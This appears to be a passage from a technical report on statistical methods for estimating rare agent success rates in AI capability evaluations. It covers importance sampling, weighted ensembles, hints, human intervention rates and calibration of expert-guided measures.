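The gain is the factor by which the method reduces the number of samples needed for a given precision. Even the best grouping saved only about half the samples, and the estimate's standard deviation was still larger than the rate being estimated. Grouping by toxicity score needed more than twice as many samples as direct sampling. A half-finished story may contain nothing toxic yet, so the score can't separate the stories that will turn toxic from the rest.

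Random grouping shows why being unbiased isn't enough. Nine in ten estimates were zero, and the rest had to be far too high for the average to be correct. An evaluator who made only one estimate would almost certainly have concluded that the model never writes toxic stories from this opening.

These gains match the ratio of the variances in the table, and they are imprecise because each variance comes from only 40 repetitions. Even without the heavy skew in these estimates, the 95% interval around 2.16 would run from about 1.3 to 3.2. Liu and colleagues also tried many ways of using the model's internal state, and the highest of several noisy gains is likely to be an overestimate. The reference rate is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7 and 2.1 per 100,000.

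The advantage shrinks when the behaviour is less rare. In a second experiment, the team estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B complies with harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per estimate and five repetitions. For categories with compliance rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, the standard deviations were no smaller than those the binomial formula gives for direct sampling. For a category with a rate of 0.25%, the standard deviation was less than half that of direct sampling.

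Weighted runs also suit agent tests because evaluators often have to correct a faulty grader afterwards. All the runs come from the original model, so the evaluator can regrade them and the estimate stays unbiased. For another opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate more than sixfold. The estimates that had used the model's internal state were still within about 2% of the new rate. Two methods that sample from a modified distribution gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples were concentrated on text that was toxic under the old definition.

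### Sampling from a modified model

Modified distributions can save many more samples when the target is fixed in advance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* samples from a version of the model altered to show the behaviour of interest more often, then corrects each sample with its importance weight. Across tests of harmful answers, sycophancy and hallucination, this matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

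To ensure the altered model can produce everything the original can, the method can mix some of the original model's probabilities into the altered model's at every token, or switch back to the original after the start of the answer. Both options also keep the two models similar, so the weights vary less.

The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial systems. Its tests covered single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. For longer exchanges, *Estimating Tail Risks* gives a formula that multiplies the weights for successive turns, but it leaves testing to future work. In an agent test, the tools' responses would cancel out of the weight, because the environment is the same for both models.

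This multiplication is a serious problem for agents because their runs are long. If the original model makes each token of a successful run 1% more likely than the altered model does, the weight of a 2,000-token run is 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, or about 440 million. Differences in opposite directions partly cancel, but a long transcript can contain many of them.

A prompt could in principle do the same job as an altered model. An evaluator could give the agent a hint, record what it does, and then compute how likely the same actions would have been without the hint. This needs only token probabilities, but it would probably work badly for models that reason in writing. If an agent writes "following the hint, I should check the log file", a sentence it would almost never write without the hint, its success gets a tiny weight and adds almost nothing to the estimate.

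### Successes that the sampler misses

An altered model can still suffer from under-coverage, in which it takes some routes to success too rarely, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* shows how much this matters. Let r be the share of the altered model's runs that succeed. Let D measure how unevenly it raises the routes, with D = 0 if every route becomes more likely by the same factor. The variance of a single weighted sample, divided by the square of the true rate, is then

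(1 − r)/r + D/r.

The first term is large when successes are still rare, and the second when some routes are underrepresented. In the earlier example with two approaches, a new prompt steered 99% of runs to approach B, although approach A accounted for half of the agent's natural successes. About half of the steered runs succeeded, so the first term is only about 1, but the second is about 2,450. With direct sampling, the two terms would have summed to 49.5. The steering therefore made the estimate 50 times as noisy, even though it made success 25 times as common.

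Most batches contain no success through approach A, so all their successes have the same small weight. Common checks look for uneven weights, so they would find no problem. *Iterative Unalignment* states that observed weights can't establish coverage of unobserved routes.

The paper's own method adjusts the model's parameters by gradient descent, rewarding a signal related to the rare event and penalising departures from the original model. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation used for the adjustment. Each event was the appearance of a particular word in a text of at most 50 tokens, chosen because its true probability could be calculated independently. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of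 magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

The Expert Completion Ratio has the same problem when the expert recognises only one route to success. Several guided runs may then give similar figures that are all too low.

### Splitting by score

Adaptive multilevel splitting, a relative of subset simulation, copies high-scoring runs and discards the rest. It needs a score that measures progress, but not an altered model or a human judge. Its ideal form is unbiased. Unlike a weighted ensemble, it keeps no runs below the current level, so every success has to pass through all the levels.

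*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies the method to a model's internal activations, the numbers from which the model computes its next token. The score is the margin by which a chosen token leads or trails its closest rival, and the event occurs when the margin reaches zero. This avoids the problem that a search through input texts often finds none that triggers the token and so returns an estimate of zero.

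However, the method no longer has the ideal guarantee. It has to create new activations between levels using a statistical approximation of those that occur in practice, and some of them may not correspond to any possible text. In tests on models with one to four layers, its estimates were less biased than those of the strongest alternative but varied more from token to token. The method is also far from agent tests, since it covers one token after a random input, and the paper leaves multi-step events to future work.

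### What agent tests would need

All of these results except the Expert Completion Ratio come from short texts. The main practical difference with agents is that they change their surroundings.

| Method | Copies of the environment | Access to the model | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Completion Ratio, random choice | not needed | repeated sampling | expert judges every proposed action |
| Weighted ensemble | needed at every checkpoint | ability to resume a run | any grouping |
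| Altered model | not needed | internals | a signal for altering the model |
| Multilevel splitting | needed at every level | ability to resume a run | a score that every success must raise |

A weighted ensemble has to copy a run that is already under way, whereas the Expert Completion Ratio avoids copying because the expert judges the proposals before the software carries one out. If the task runs inside a virtual machine, the evaluator can take a snapshot of its files, memory and running programs, and start several copies from it. Each copy also needs the transcript, any hidden reasoning the harness retains, and the original run's remaining budget.

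Live services are harder to copy. If a run has opened an email account, four copies of the run share one inbox, and a message that one copy deletes is gone for the other three. The copies no longer behave as separate agents would, so the proof doesn't apply. Evaluators would have to replace live services with copyable simulations, or place the checkpoints before the agent first contacts a live service.

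Copying also helps only if the copies go on to do different things, so the agent should not sample at a temperature near zero.

A signal of progress is harder to supply than a snapshot. The ideal signal is the chance that the agent will succeed given everything it has done so far. *Iterative Unalignment* points out that, before the first action, this is the probability the evaluator wants to know. Training a second model to predict it doesn't help much either, because an agent that succeeds once in a million runs provides only one positive example per million runs.

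An expert can often tell a promising run from a hopeless one without having seen the agent succeed. A weighted ensemble could use that judgement to group the runs. For example, the evaluator could pause 16 agents every five messages and ask the expert to sort them into "on track", "unclear" and "stuck". The software would then copy and drop runs within each group. If the expert is wrong, the estimate becomes noisier but stays unbiased, because the grouping affects the weights only through the group totals. This is an inference from the proof, and a limited search found no published test of it, with or without a human expert, on an agent doing multi-step tasks.

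The expert would also have fewer items to review. With 16 agents and a limit of 30 messages, there are five pauses before the end, so there are at most 80 transcripts to sort, compared with up to 480 individual actions in a single guided run. Each transcript takes longer to read than one action, although the expert could concentrate on what has happened since the last pause.

The greatest risk is a run that succeeds after the expert has called it stuck. In the example with 16 agents, the single success from the stuck group added more to the estimate than the four from the promising group combined. If such successes are rare, most batches will contain none and the estimate will usually be too low, even though it is right on average. The evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the stuck group more places than its prospects seem to justify, but this leaves fewer for the runs the expert expects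 to succeed.

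## Hints and human interventions as measures of independent ability

The estimators above require many hours of expert judgement, a copyable environment or access to the model's internals. Simpler measures of help require none of these. An evaluator can give the agent a hint and see how much better it does, add help until it succeeds, or let people work with it as usual and count how often they step in. A report that an agent "needed help" could refer to any of these methods, but they measure different things.

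| Measure | What the evaluator records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hint gain | the change in performance when every run gets the same help | how often the agent would find that information alone |
| Help threshold | the least help with which the agent succeeds | how likely success is at each level of help |
| Intervention rate | how often a person steps in | what would have happened if nobody had |

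Expert bits are closest to the help threshold, because they add up the help in a run that succeeded.

### A hint that raised the score ninefold

In October 2026, two independent researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo by chat. It had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it built two. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) turns the first two shifts into a simulated task that agents can repeat. A language model plays the workers, the shops and the city, and the score is the number of acceptable lamps that reach the client by 17:00 on the second day.

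The researchers ran the task with five seeds, numbers that fix a simulation's random choices. Each seed sets the facts the real workers never observed, such as the stock of shops they didn't visit. Everything they did observe stays the same. GPT-6.1 Sol made one attempt per seed without help and one with a page of notes "left by a previous project manager". The notes cover where to buy parts, who can wire them, and what earlier managers did wrong.

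| Seed | Lamps without the hint | Main problem without the hint | Lamps with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | too few lights | 10 |
| 11 | 0 | ordered the wired lights too late | 7 |
| 12 | 0 | refused stands and strapped lights to water bottles | 9 |
| 13 | 1 | too few lights | 13 |
| 14 | 0 | refused a stand and wrapped a light around a bottle | 7 |
| Mean | 1.0 | | 9.2 |

The 95% interval for the unaided mean runs from 0.0 to 2.6 lamps, and the interval for the hinted mean runs from 7.4 to 11.2. Both intervals are rough because they come from five seeds with one attempt each. But the gain is hardly in doubt, because the model did better with the hint on every seed, as it also did in two rounds on earlier versions of the simulator.

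Ahmed and Khalil conclude that the hint mattered most for stands. Without it, the model turned down folding phone stands at 120 to 220 pounds because it compared their price with the price of an electrical part rather than with the whole budget. The hint warns against exactly this mistake. But stands were the main problem on only two of the five seeds, and the hint also covers lights and timing. To find out which advice helped, the researchers would have to run the task again with parts of the hint removed.

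The same page helped Claude Opus 5.5 much less. Over three attempts per seed, its mean rose from 2.2 lamps to 4.6, half of Sol's mean with the hint. Opus did better than Sol without the hint, but that order is uncertain because Sol's unaided mean was as high as 2.4 in earlier rounds. The researchers had revised the hint around Sol's mistakes, and the two models ran in different harnesses. A hint gain is therefore specific to one agent and one hint, not a general measure of how much guidance a task requires.

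A mean number of lamps isn't a success probability either. Counting successes from the individual results gives quite different pictures, depending on what counts as a success. (Nine lamps is what the researchers' own reference plan delivers.)

| Definition of success | Sol, no hint | Sol, hint | Opus, no hint | Opus, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one lamp | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
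| At least nine lamps | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

The hint doubled Opus's mean but hardly changed its chance of delivering at least one lamp. In several hinted runs, Opus had plenty of wired lights but no suitable stand to put them on.

The simulator also favours the plan in the notes, because the simulated technicians who wired the lights kept all 20 of their promised times, whereas the real technicians in Cairo missed three of five. Ahmed and Khalil replayed Sol's hinted runs with realistic delays and estimate a loss of between 0.04 and 2.3 lamps per run, depending on the length of the delays, which would still leave a large gain.

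### From a hint to unaided success

A simple formula shows what a hint experiment leaves unmeasured. Let r be the chance that the agent finds the hint's information on its own. Its unaided success probability is then

p = r × P(success | found) + (1 − r) × P(success | not found).

The success rate with the hint estimates the first conditional probability, but the experiment doesn't measure r. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with the information and never without it. Then p is 45% if the agent finds the information in half of its runs, but only 0.09% if it finds it in one run in a thousand. An evaluator who sees only the hinted runs can't distinguish these two cases.

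Estimating r requires unaided runs, so rare events are again hard to measure. Sol found the reference plan in none of its five unaided attempts, which is compatible with any r up to about 45%.

The hinted rate may also be too high for the formula, because the agent gets the hint at the start and spends no time finding it. On seed 11, Sol found the right parts and the right technician without help, but it didn't order the wired lights until 14:19 on the second day, and its two finished lamps were still two minutes from the client's door at the deadline. Success rates measured with golden solutions can be too high for the same reason.

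### Adding help until the agent succeeds

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trainee-Bench, a benchmark that simulates a workplace in which the agent is a new intern. On a subset of the hard tasks, a person gave GPT-4o hints in stages, with more guidance at each stage, and its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83.

That score is the share of checkpoints passed, which can be far higher than the share of tasks completed. Across all the benchmark's hard tasks, GPT-4o working alone had a checkpoint score of 0.19 but completed 3% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, completed 32% of them alone, so newer models may not need the help that GPT-4o needed.

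Two of the tasks show how the gains arose. In the first, the agent has to choose advertising channels that reach the most people within a budget.

| Help with the advertising task | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| Correct population data | 0.62 |
| Advice to treat the task as a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a limit) | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The value of a hint depends on which other hints the agent already has. The population data add 0.31 to the score on their own, but only 0.15 once the agent has the advice about the algorithm. Assigning each hint a fixed number of points and adding them up would therefore give the wrong total.

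In the other task, planning a staff event, GPT-4o scored 0.17 alone and 0.72 once it had the valid dates and the necessary files. Neither explaining how to use the data nor providing the full strategy changed the score. Fu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the final calculations, which the agent couldn't do accurately even when it knew what to calculate. The help threshold is therefore two hints for the advertising task. For the staff event, no hint was enough, so the evaluator can record only that the threshold is more help than the hints provided.

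Chance can also produce an apparent threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts and hints make no difference. The evaluator lets it try once without help, then once with each of three successively larger hints, stopping at the first success. In 46% of tests the agent will seem to have needed a hint, and in another 24% it will seem to need more than the largest one. Having the agent make several fresh attempts at every level prevents this mistake, but then the evaluator is measuring success rates, and the attempts without help are already enough to estimate the agent's chance of succeeding alone.

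### When help lowers the score

An agent can do worse with help than without it, so its success with help is not an upper limit on its success alone. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a clear example in *InnovatorBench*, a benchmark of 20 research tasks on language models. Scores are calibrated so that a baseline gets about 0 and a reference solution about 80. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 with and without the reference solution as a hint.

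| Research area | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Loss design | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Reward design | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Data construction | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Data filtering | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Scaffold construction | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 13.9 |

The hint helped the agent design loss and reward functions, which define what a model learns to optimise. These areas involve the most exploration, which the hint let the agent skip. In other areas, Wu, Fu and colleagues say the agent's coding ability limited it. It tried to reproduce the given solution exactly, but small errors in the training and inference scripts ruined the results. Without the hint, it used its own methods, which it could get working.

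The 20 tasks are spread over six areas, so each row covers only a few tasks and some of these differences may be chance. But even in the two areas that improved, the scores remained far below 80. The agent knew what to do and still couldn't do most of it, which suggests that missing ideas were only part of the problem.

For a safety evaluator, the lower scores matter more. An agent that fails with a detailed hint could still succeed another way, particularly if the hint commits it to a method it can't carry out.

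### How often a person steps in

Hints are the same for every run, whereas people who work with an agent usually help in response to what it does. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, measure this with the human intervention rate:

human intervention rate = human steps / all steps in the interaction.

A human step may be an answer to the agent's question, a comment on its work or permission for an action. All count equally, so one decisive correction in a run of 50 steps gives a rate of 2%, while ten routine confirmations in a run of 20 steps give 50%.

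The benchmark has 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. Five older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted each task both alone and with a simulated human partner, played by GPT-4.1. The partner raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points on average, but the results varied widely.

| Model and domain | Success alone | Success with a partner | Human share of steps |
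|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, research | 13.3% | 66.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4.1, coding | 39.1% | 52.2% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, coding | 26.1% | 52.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4.1, airline service | 16.1% | 9.7% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, research | 0% | 0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bargaining | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 never succeeded alone at research or bargaining, yet humans took 11% of the steps in research and 94% in bargaining. In research, it usually submitted a finished proposal without consulting its partner much. A low intervention rate can therefore mean that an agent is too confident to ask for help.

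Across all 30 combinations of model and domain, the rank correlation between the human share of steps and unaided success is about −0.15. The combinations share models and domains, so they aren't independent evidence, but an evaluator who knew only the intervention rate could have predicted very little about unaided success. Wu, Huang and colleagues also report that larger gains from the partner aren't associated with higher intervention rates.

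The size of the gain also needs careful interpretation. In the customer-service tasks, the simulated customer has facts that the agent needs, so an agent working alone may fail because it lacks information rather than ability. Coding and research tasks allow a fairer comparison because the agent has the full specification or research goal from the start.

The researchers also report a rescue rate, which is the share of tasks the agent failed alone but completed with a partner. GPT-4.1's rescue rate in research was 65.4%, or 17 of 26 failures. The rescue rate doesn't count tasks the agent solved alone but failed with a partner. In airline service, GPT-4.1 solved five of 31 tasks alone and three with a partner. Two of those three were rescues, so with a partner it must have failed four of the five tasks it had solved alone. Each setting was run only once, so some of these changes may be due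 to chance.

How a person helps can matter more than how often they help. In another experiment, the researchers kept the tasks and the human's authority fixed and changed only the simulated person's interaction style. In bargaining, this changed the success rate by 63 percentage points but the human share of steps by only 4 points.

The rate itself is also unclear, because the paper reports two sets of human shares for GPT-4.1 with an equal partner. One is an "interaction ratio" of 32.2% in coding and 19.9% in research, and the other is an "intervention rate" of 22% in coding and 7% in research. The two measures may count different steps.

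### OpenAI's intervention figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an intervention rate for coding agents working on real tasks from OpenAI's own researchers. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long each would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks "involved 1 or more interventions".

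This rate counts tasks, so a task with one correction counts the same as a task with fifty. It can't be compared with a share of steps. OpenAI's text and its notes on methods don't define an intervention, so it's unclear whether a clarifying answer or an approval would count.

The intervention count shows only that somebody stepped in on these tasks, and some of those runs might have succeeded anyway. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* both reported that the tasks "required" an intervention, which is a natural reading because OpenAI says that agents need significant steering to succeed.

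Nor can an evaluator subtract the intervention rate from one to get the agent's unaided success rate. The intervention rate describes successful tasks only, while the unaided success rate is a share of all tasks. Let u be the share of all tasks that succeed with no intervention, and i the share in which a person intervenes, whatever the outcome. If the mere availability of help doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the unaided success rate p must satisfy

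u ≤ p ≤ u + i.

The lower limit on the agent's success rate when working alone counts only the tasks that succeeded without an intervention, since those would have succeeded with nobody watching. The upper limit also counts every task with an intervention, as if all of them would have succeeded without one.

The table shows three invented workplaces, each with 100 tasks. In each, people intervened in 56% of the successful runs and in none of the failed ones. In workplace C, people also abandoned 40 runs, which the analyst left out as uncertain.

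| | Workplace A | Workplace B | Workplace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without an intervention | 40 | 8 | 24 |
| Succeeded with an intervention | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Failed | 10 | 82 | 6 |
| Abandoned | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Reported success rate | 90% | 18% | 90% |
| Possible unaided success rate | 40–90% | 8–18% | 24–94% |

One minus the intervention rate is 44% for each workplace, which is far too high for workplace B. Workplaces A and C would publish identical figures, although the agents in A completed many more tasks without help. The range for C is wide because abandoning a run is also a human decision, and nobody knows how the 40 abandoned runs would have ended.

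OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If researchers tend to abandon runs that are going badly, and the classifier can't tell how those runs would have ended, the published success rates are too high for the full set of tasks. The intervention rate could be too high or too low.

### Who decides when to help

The intervention rate among successful runs equals one minus the unaided success rate only if people intervene in exactly the runs that would otherwise fail and make every one of them succeed. Few people could do this, because they would have to know in advance which runs will fail.

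The same agent can have different intervention rates under different supervisors. Suppose an agent gets stuck on half of its tasks but recovers by itself from 60% of these, so that it completes 80% of tasks alone. A patient supervisor who waits until a run has clearly failed intervenes in 20% of tasks, while an impatient one who steps in whenever the agent is stuck intervenes in 50%. If every intervention works, the agent finishes every task under both supervisors. Under a third supervisor who never intervenes, it finishes 80%.

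Early help can also do harm, which makes the record even harder to interpret. In one part of HAS-Bench, the simulated person volunteered information at a fixed point in coding and research tasks. Compared with an equal partnership, GPT-4.1 completed 27 additional tasks but failed 13 that it had previously solved. Wu, Huang and colleagues attribute the failures they examined to intervening too early and to redundant or distracting information.

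The mix of tasks can also change. OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate longer and higher-level tasks than they did in January. If people hand over harder work as agents improve, the intervention rate may stay level or rise while the agents become more independent. Sorting tasks by how long they take a human reduces this effect, but two six-hour tasks can differ greatly in how much judgement they require.

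Some help goes unrecorded. On the last afternoon in Cairo, the managing model stopped responding without having told the workers when to leave for the client's address, and at 16:25 one of them proposed setting off anyway. An evaluator who counted only a designated supervisor's interventions would have missed this help.

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by choosing some tasks at random before work begins and forbidding any help with them. The success rate on those tasks is an ordinary end-to-end estimate, which works well for an agent that often succeeds and poorly for one that almost never does.

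## What calibration would take, and which decisions the estimates can support

No published study appears to have checked a measure of help against known success rates on tasks that an agent completes only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. These are the tasks that need such a measure, because repeated runs are enough to estimate success rates on the others. Checking this is possible but expensive.

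### A calibration study for expert bits

The number of bits can't determine a success rate by itself, because trivial steps add bits without making a task harder. A study could therefore fit a formula that uses the number of steps k as well as the bits B:

log₂(p / (1 − p)) = a + bB + ck.

For small p, the left side nearly equals log₂ p. In that range, the original conversion is equivalent to a = 0, b = −1 and c = 0, and subtracting one bit per step changes c to 1. The original estimate is too low when most steps are easy, and the estimate with c = 1 is too high when most are hard, so a fit would probably put c between 0 and 1.

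The study needs pairs of tasks and agents, because the same task can be easy for one agent and nearly impossible for another. Eighty pairs would be a reasonable start, with 16 in each of five bands of success rate: around 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 95%.

1. The evaluator runs each agent unaided on its task until the estimated success rate reaches the chosen precision. Short pilot runs sort the pairs into bands, and a tighter message limit can turn a task with frequent successes into one with rare ones.
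2. An expert guides each agent through its task five times. Two other experts then mark every acceptable action in the saved lists, without seeing the guide's choices or the success rates.
3. The evaluator fits a, b and c to half of the pairs.
4. With the formula fixed, the evaluator predicts the success rates of the other half, whose tasks and models played no part in the fit.

The extra experts show how much of the error comes from human disagreement. If one expert's markings give 10 bits and another's give 14 for the same lists, the original conversion gives estimates that differ by a factor of 16, and no choice of a or c will remove that difference. Marking every acceptable action also lets the evaluator test the Expert Completion Ratio on the same runs. Guided runs that fail should stay in the data, recorded as needing "at least this many bits", because dropping them would make hard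 tasks look easier.

The formula also has to beat one that uses only the number of steps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) shows why. It tested predicting whether a run has failed by multiplying together the agent's stated confidence at each step, then replaced those confidences with stand-ins that contained no information about the agent's confidence, such as random numbers. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based world, the stand-ins had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 and did at least as well as the real confidences in all but one comparison. (AUC is the chance that a score puts a randomly chosen success and failure in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing.) This is probably because long runs fail more often, and multiplying more numbers below one tends to give a lower score. The effect was weaker on a shopping benchmark and small on another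 benchmark, REAL.

Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't avoid the need for calibration either. In the same experiments, GPT-5.1's stated confidence was consistently higher than its success rate, by an average of 0.24 to 0.66 depending on the benchmark and prompting method.

### What the study would cost

Most of the cost comes from establishing the true rates. For a standard error equal to a share r of the true rate, the number of unaided runs is

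n = (1 − p) / (p × r²).

| True success rate | Runs for a standard error of 10% of the rate | Runs for 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,900 | 11,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 100 | 11 |

A reference rate with a 30% error, rather than 10%, would be precise enough to detect failures like those in the 2024 test by Højmark and colleagues, where expert best-of-N was typically wrong by a factor of 40. With a 30% error and at least 100 runs for every pair, the 80 pairs require 200,000 runs, 89% of them for the rarest band.

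The agents would produce at most about 6 billion tokens with the limits that Højmark and colleagues used, 30 messages of up to 1,024 tokens, which a large laboratory could afford. The total would be 20 trillion with 100 million tokens per attempt, as in AISI's network simulation.

Calibration would also take a lot of the experts' time. With five guided runs per pair, 15 steps per run, 16 actions per step and three experts judging each action, the total is 288,000 judgements, or 4,800 hours at a minute each. Identical commands need only one judgement, which would save time on short commands but not on long scripts.

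Even then, there would be little evidence about rare successes. The 200,000 runs provide only 80 points for relating bits to success, and only eight of the test pairs would be in the rarest band. If the formula predicted all eight to within a factor of ten, it could still miss by more than that on up to 31% of similar tasks, by the same arithmetic as for unbroken failures. Reducing this figure to 5% would take 59 rare tasks without a miss, and about 655,000 unaided runs.

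Weighted ensembles and other unbiased estimators could supply the reference rates with fewer runs. But if a batch misses one route to success, its reference rate will be too low, and a formula calibrated to that rate would also underestimate the chance of success.

### From common successes to rare ones

The easier alternative is to fit the formula on tasks with success rates above 10% and extend it to tasks with lower rates, but this can go wrong in several ways.

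Tasks that an agent often completes consist mostly of easy steps, while those it rarely completes usually contain hard steps, where the original formula has a different error. For example, subtracting one bit per step is nearly right when most steps are easy, so it would look excellent in a study of tasks the agent often completes, but it greatly overestimates the chance of success on tasks with many hard steps.

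Rare successes may also come about in a different way from common ones. Suppose an agent's usual approach succeeds with probability 2^(−B), and the agent also has a 1 in 500 chance of guessing the answer, whatever the task. At 5 bits, the usual approach works 3.1% of the time and the total success rate is 3.3%, a difference no realistic study could detect. At 15 bits, the usual approach works 0.003% of the time, but the total is still 0.2%. A formula fitted to the easier tasks would underestimate the success rate at 15 bits by a factor of 66.

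A small error in the fit also skews the prediction more as the number of bits grows. If the true value of b is −0.9 but the estimate is −1, the prediction is off by a factor of 1.2 at 3 bits and 4 at 20 bits.

A theory of how success depends on bits might justify extending the curve, but nobody has one. So any fit would apply only to the range of success rates the study measured.

### The precedent in schools

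Education researchers have used the help that pupils need to predict what they can do alone. *Addressing The Assessment Challenge In An Online System* (Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger, 2009) describes a system that tutors pupils while it assesses them, because separate assessment takes time away from teaching. The system counts the help a pupil needs as part of the evidence. Feng and Heffernan (2010) showed that this information improves predictions of scores on the Massachusetts state mathematics test.

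*The “Assistance” Model* (Wang and Heffernan, 2011) uses the hints and attempts a pupil needed on one question to predict whether the pupil will get the next one right. The data came from 200 pupils aged 12 to 14 using ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor that gives hints on request and allows repeated attempts until the answer is right. Wang and Heffernan sorted the pupils' work by these hints and attempts, then counted how often the pupils in each group got the next question right.

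| Hints used on the previous question | One attempt | Two to five attempts | Six or more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 63% |
| Up to half | 65% | 69% | 65% |
| More than half, but not all | 63% | 61% | 54% |
| All | 39% | 48% | 44% |

Pupils who needed more help generally did worse on the next question, but adding up hints and attempts would sometimes rank them in the wrong order. Among pupils who used every hint, those who then needed only one attempt did worst. They may have read the answer in the last hint and copied it, while the others were still trying to work it out.

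The order of hints and attempts is also informative. Zhu (2014), in *A Prediction Model Uses the Sequence of Attempts and Hints*, concluded that attempting a problem first is a better sign than asking for a hint first. Ostrow, Donnelly and Heffernan (2015) compared 441 scoring schemes to find the penalties for each hint and attempt that best fit the data. Nobody has fitted penalties to data for expert best-of-N, where the penalty for each position comes from a prior that Phuong and colleagues picked.

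The table of hints and attempts predicted modestly well, with an AUC of 0.61 on pupils whose data were not used to fit it. Knowledge tracing, a standard model that estimates from a pupil's record of right and wrong answers whether they have learned a skill, reached 0.73. Combining the two raised this to 0.737, a small but statistically reliable gain. Wang and Heffernan conclude that information about help is weak alone but useful as an addition. The table has only 12 numbers, though, compared with 372 for knowledge tracing.

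This is encouraging for the idea of calibrating help, but calibration is easier in schools. Every success rate in the table is between 39% and 74%, so a few hundred observations per cell are plenty. Every pupil gets the same hints, whereas an expert's judgement varies. Next year's 13-year-olds will also resemble this year's much more closely than a new AI model resembles its predecessor, particularly if the new model comes with a new harness.

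The quantity being estimated also differs, because a pupil's next question tests the same skill with new numbers, while an agent's success probability is for one fixed task. The pupil may also have learned from the hints, whereas the agent starts each attempt with no memory of the help.

The percentages in the school data are probably too high for pupils in general, because Wang and Heffernan used a pupil's work on a problem set only if the pupil had eventually mastered the set, typically by answering three questions in a row correctly. Leaving out failed guided runs makes an agent's estimates too high in the same way.

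### Ranking agents without a probability

Bits could still show which of two agents is closer to having a capability, even if nobody can convert them into a success rate. The UK Government BEIS documentation gives their purpose as distinguishing agents that are close to having a capability from those that are far from it.

The 2024 test found almost no relation between bits and success, but it is only weak evidence against this use because its ten tasks had very different lengths. Comparing several agents on one task removes much of this problem, but agents still divide their work into messages differently, so the evaluator should either fix what counts as a step or report steps and bits separately.

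A fair comparison also needs the same number of samples and the same experts, who should not know which agent they are guiding. An expert who expects the newer model to do better may be more willing to accept its first suggestion.

The main question is whether agents that need fewer bits succeed more often. Testing this takes much less work than testing a probability estimate, because the evaluator only needs to know which agent succeeds more often. Suppose one agent completes a task once in 1,000 attempts on average and another once in 100. With 1,000 unaided runs of each, the better agent will have more successes about 99.8% of the time. The evaluator can then check whether the agent with more successes also needed fewer bits.

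Comparing three agents on one task isn't enough to test the score, because a score unrelated to ability would still put them in the right order one time in six. With four agents, the chance is one in 24. A better test would repeat the comparison over many tasks and include agents of similar ability, because almost any score can separate a very weak agent from a very strong one.

Another test follows a single agent as it improves. The evaluator records how many bits of help the agent needs on milestones it always fails alone, then gives it a better harness or waits for the next version of the model. If bits measure how close the agent is to succeeding alone, it should start to pass the low-bit milestones before the high-bit ones. A score with no predictive value would correctly pick which of two milestones the agent passes first half the time, and would be right on 15 or more of 20 independent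 pairs only 2% of the time.

If bits passed these tests, evaluators could use them to decide which capabilities to retest most often or where to spend a limited elicitation budget. They could also track whether successive models need less help on the same tasks. None of these uses requires a success rate, and a wrong ranking would waste some testing. Deciding whether to release a model does require one, because that decision depends on how likely the harm is.

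### Why safety decisions need an upper bound

A lower bound, such as "this agent succeeds at least 1% of the time", can justify adding safeguards. Deciding that safeguards are unnecessary requires an upper bound, such as "this agent succeeds at most 1% of the time". Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* includes this requirement in its definition of a capability evaluation, whose result should be an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a given deployment.

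Most of the methods that work for rare successes give lower bounds or estimates that tend to be too low, because they leave out some ways to succeed. Expert bits give no reliable bound. If an evaluator in the 2024 test had cleared every task with an estimate below 1%, they would have cleared five of the ten. The agents completed four of those five in 25% to 96% of their unaided runs.

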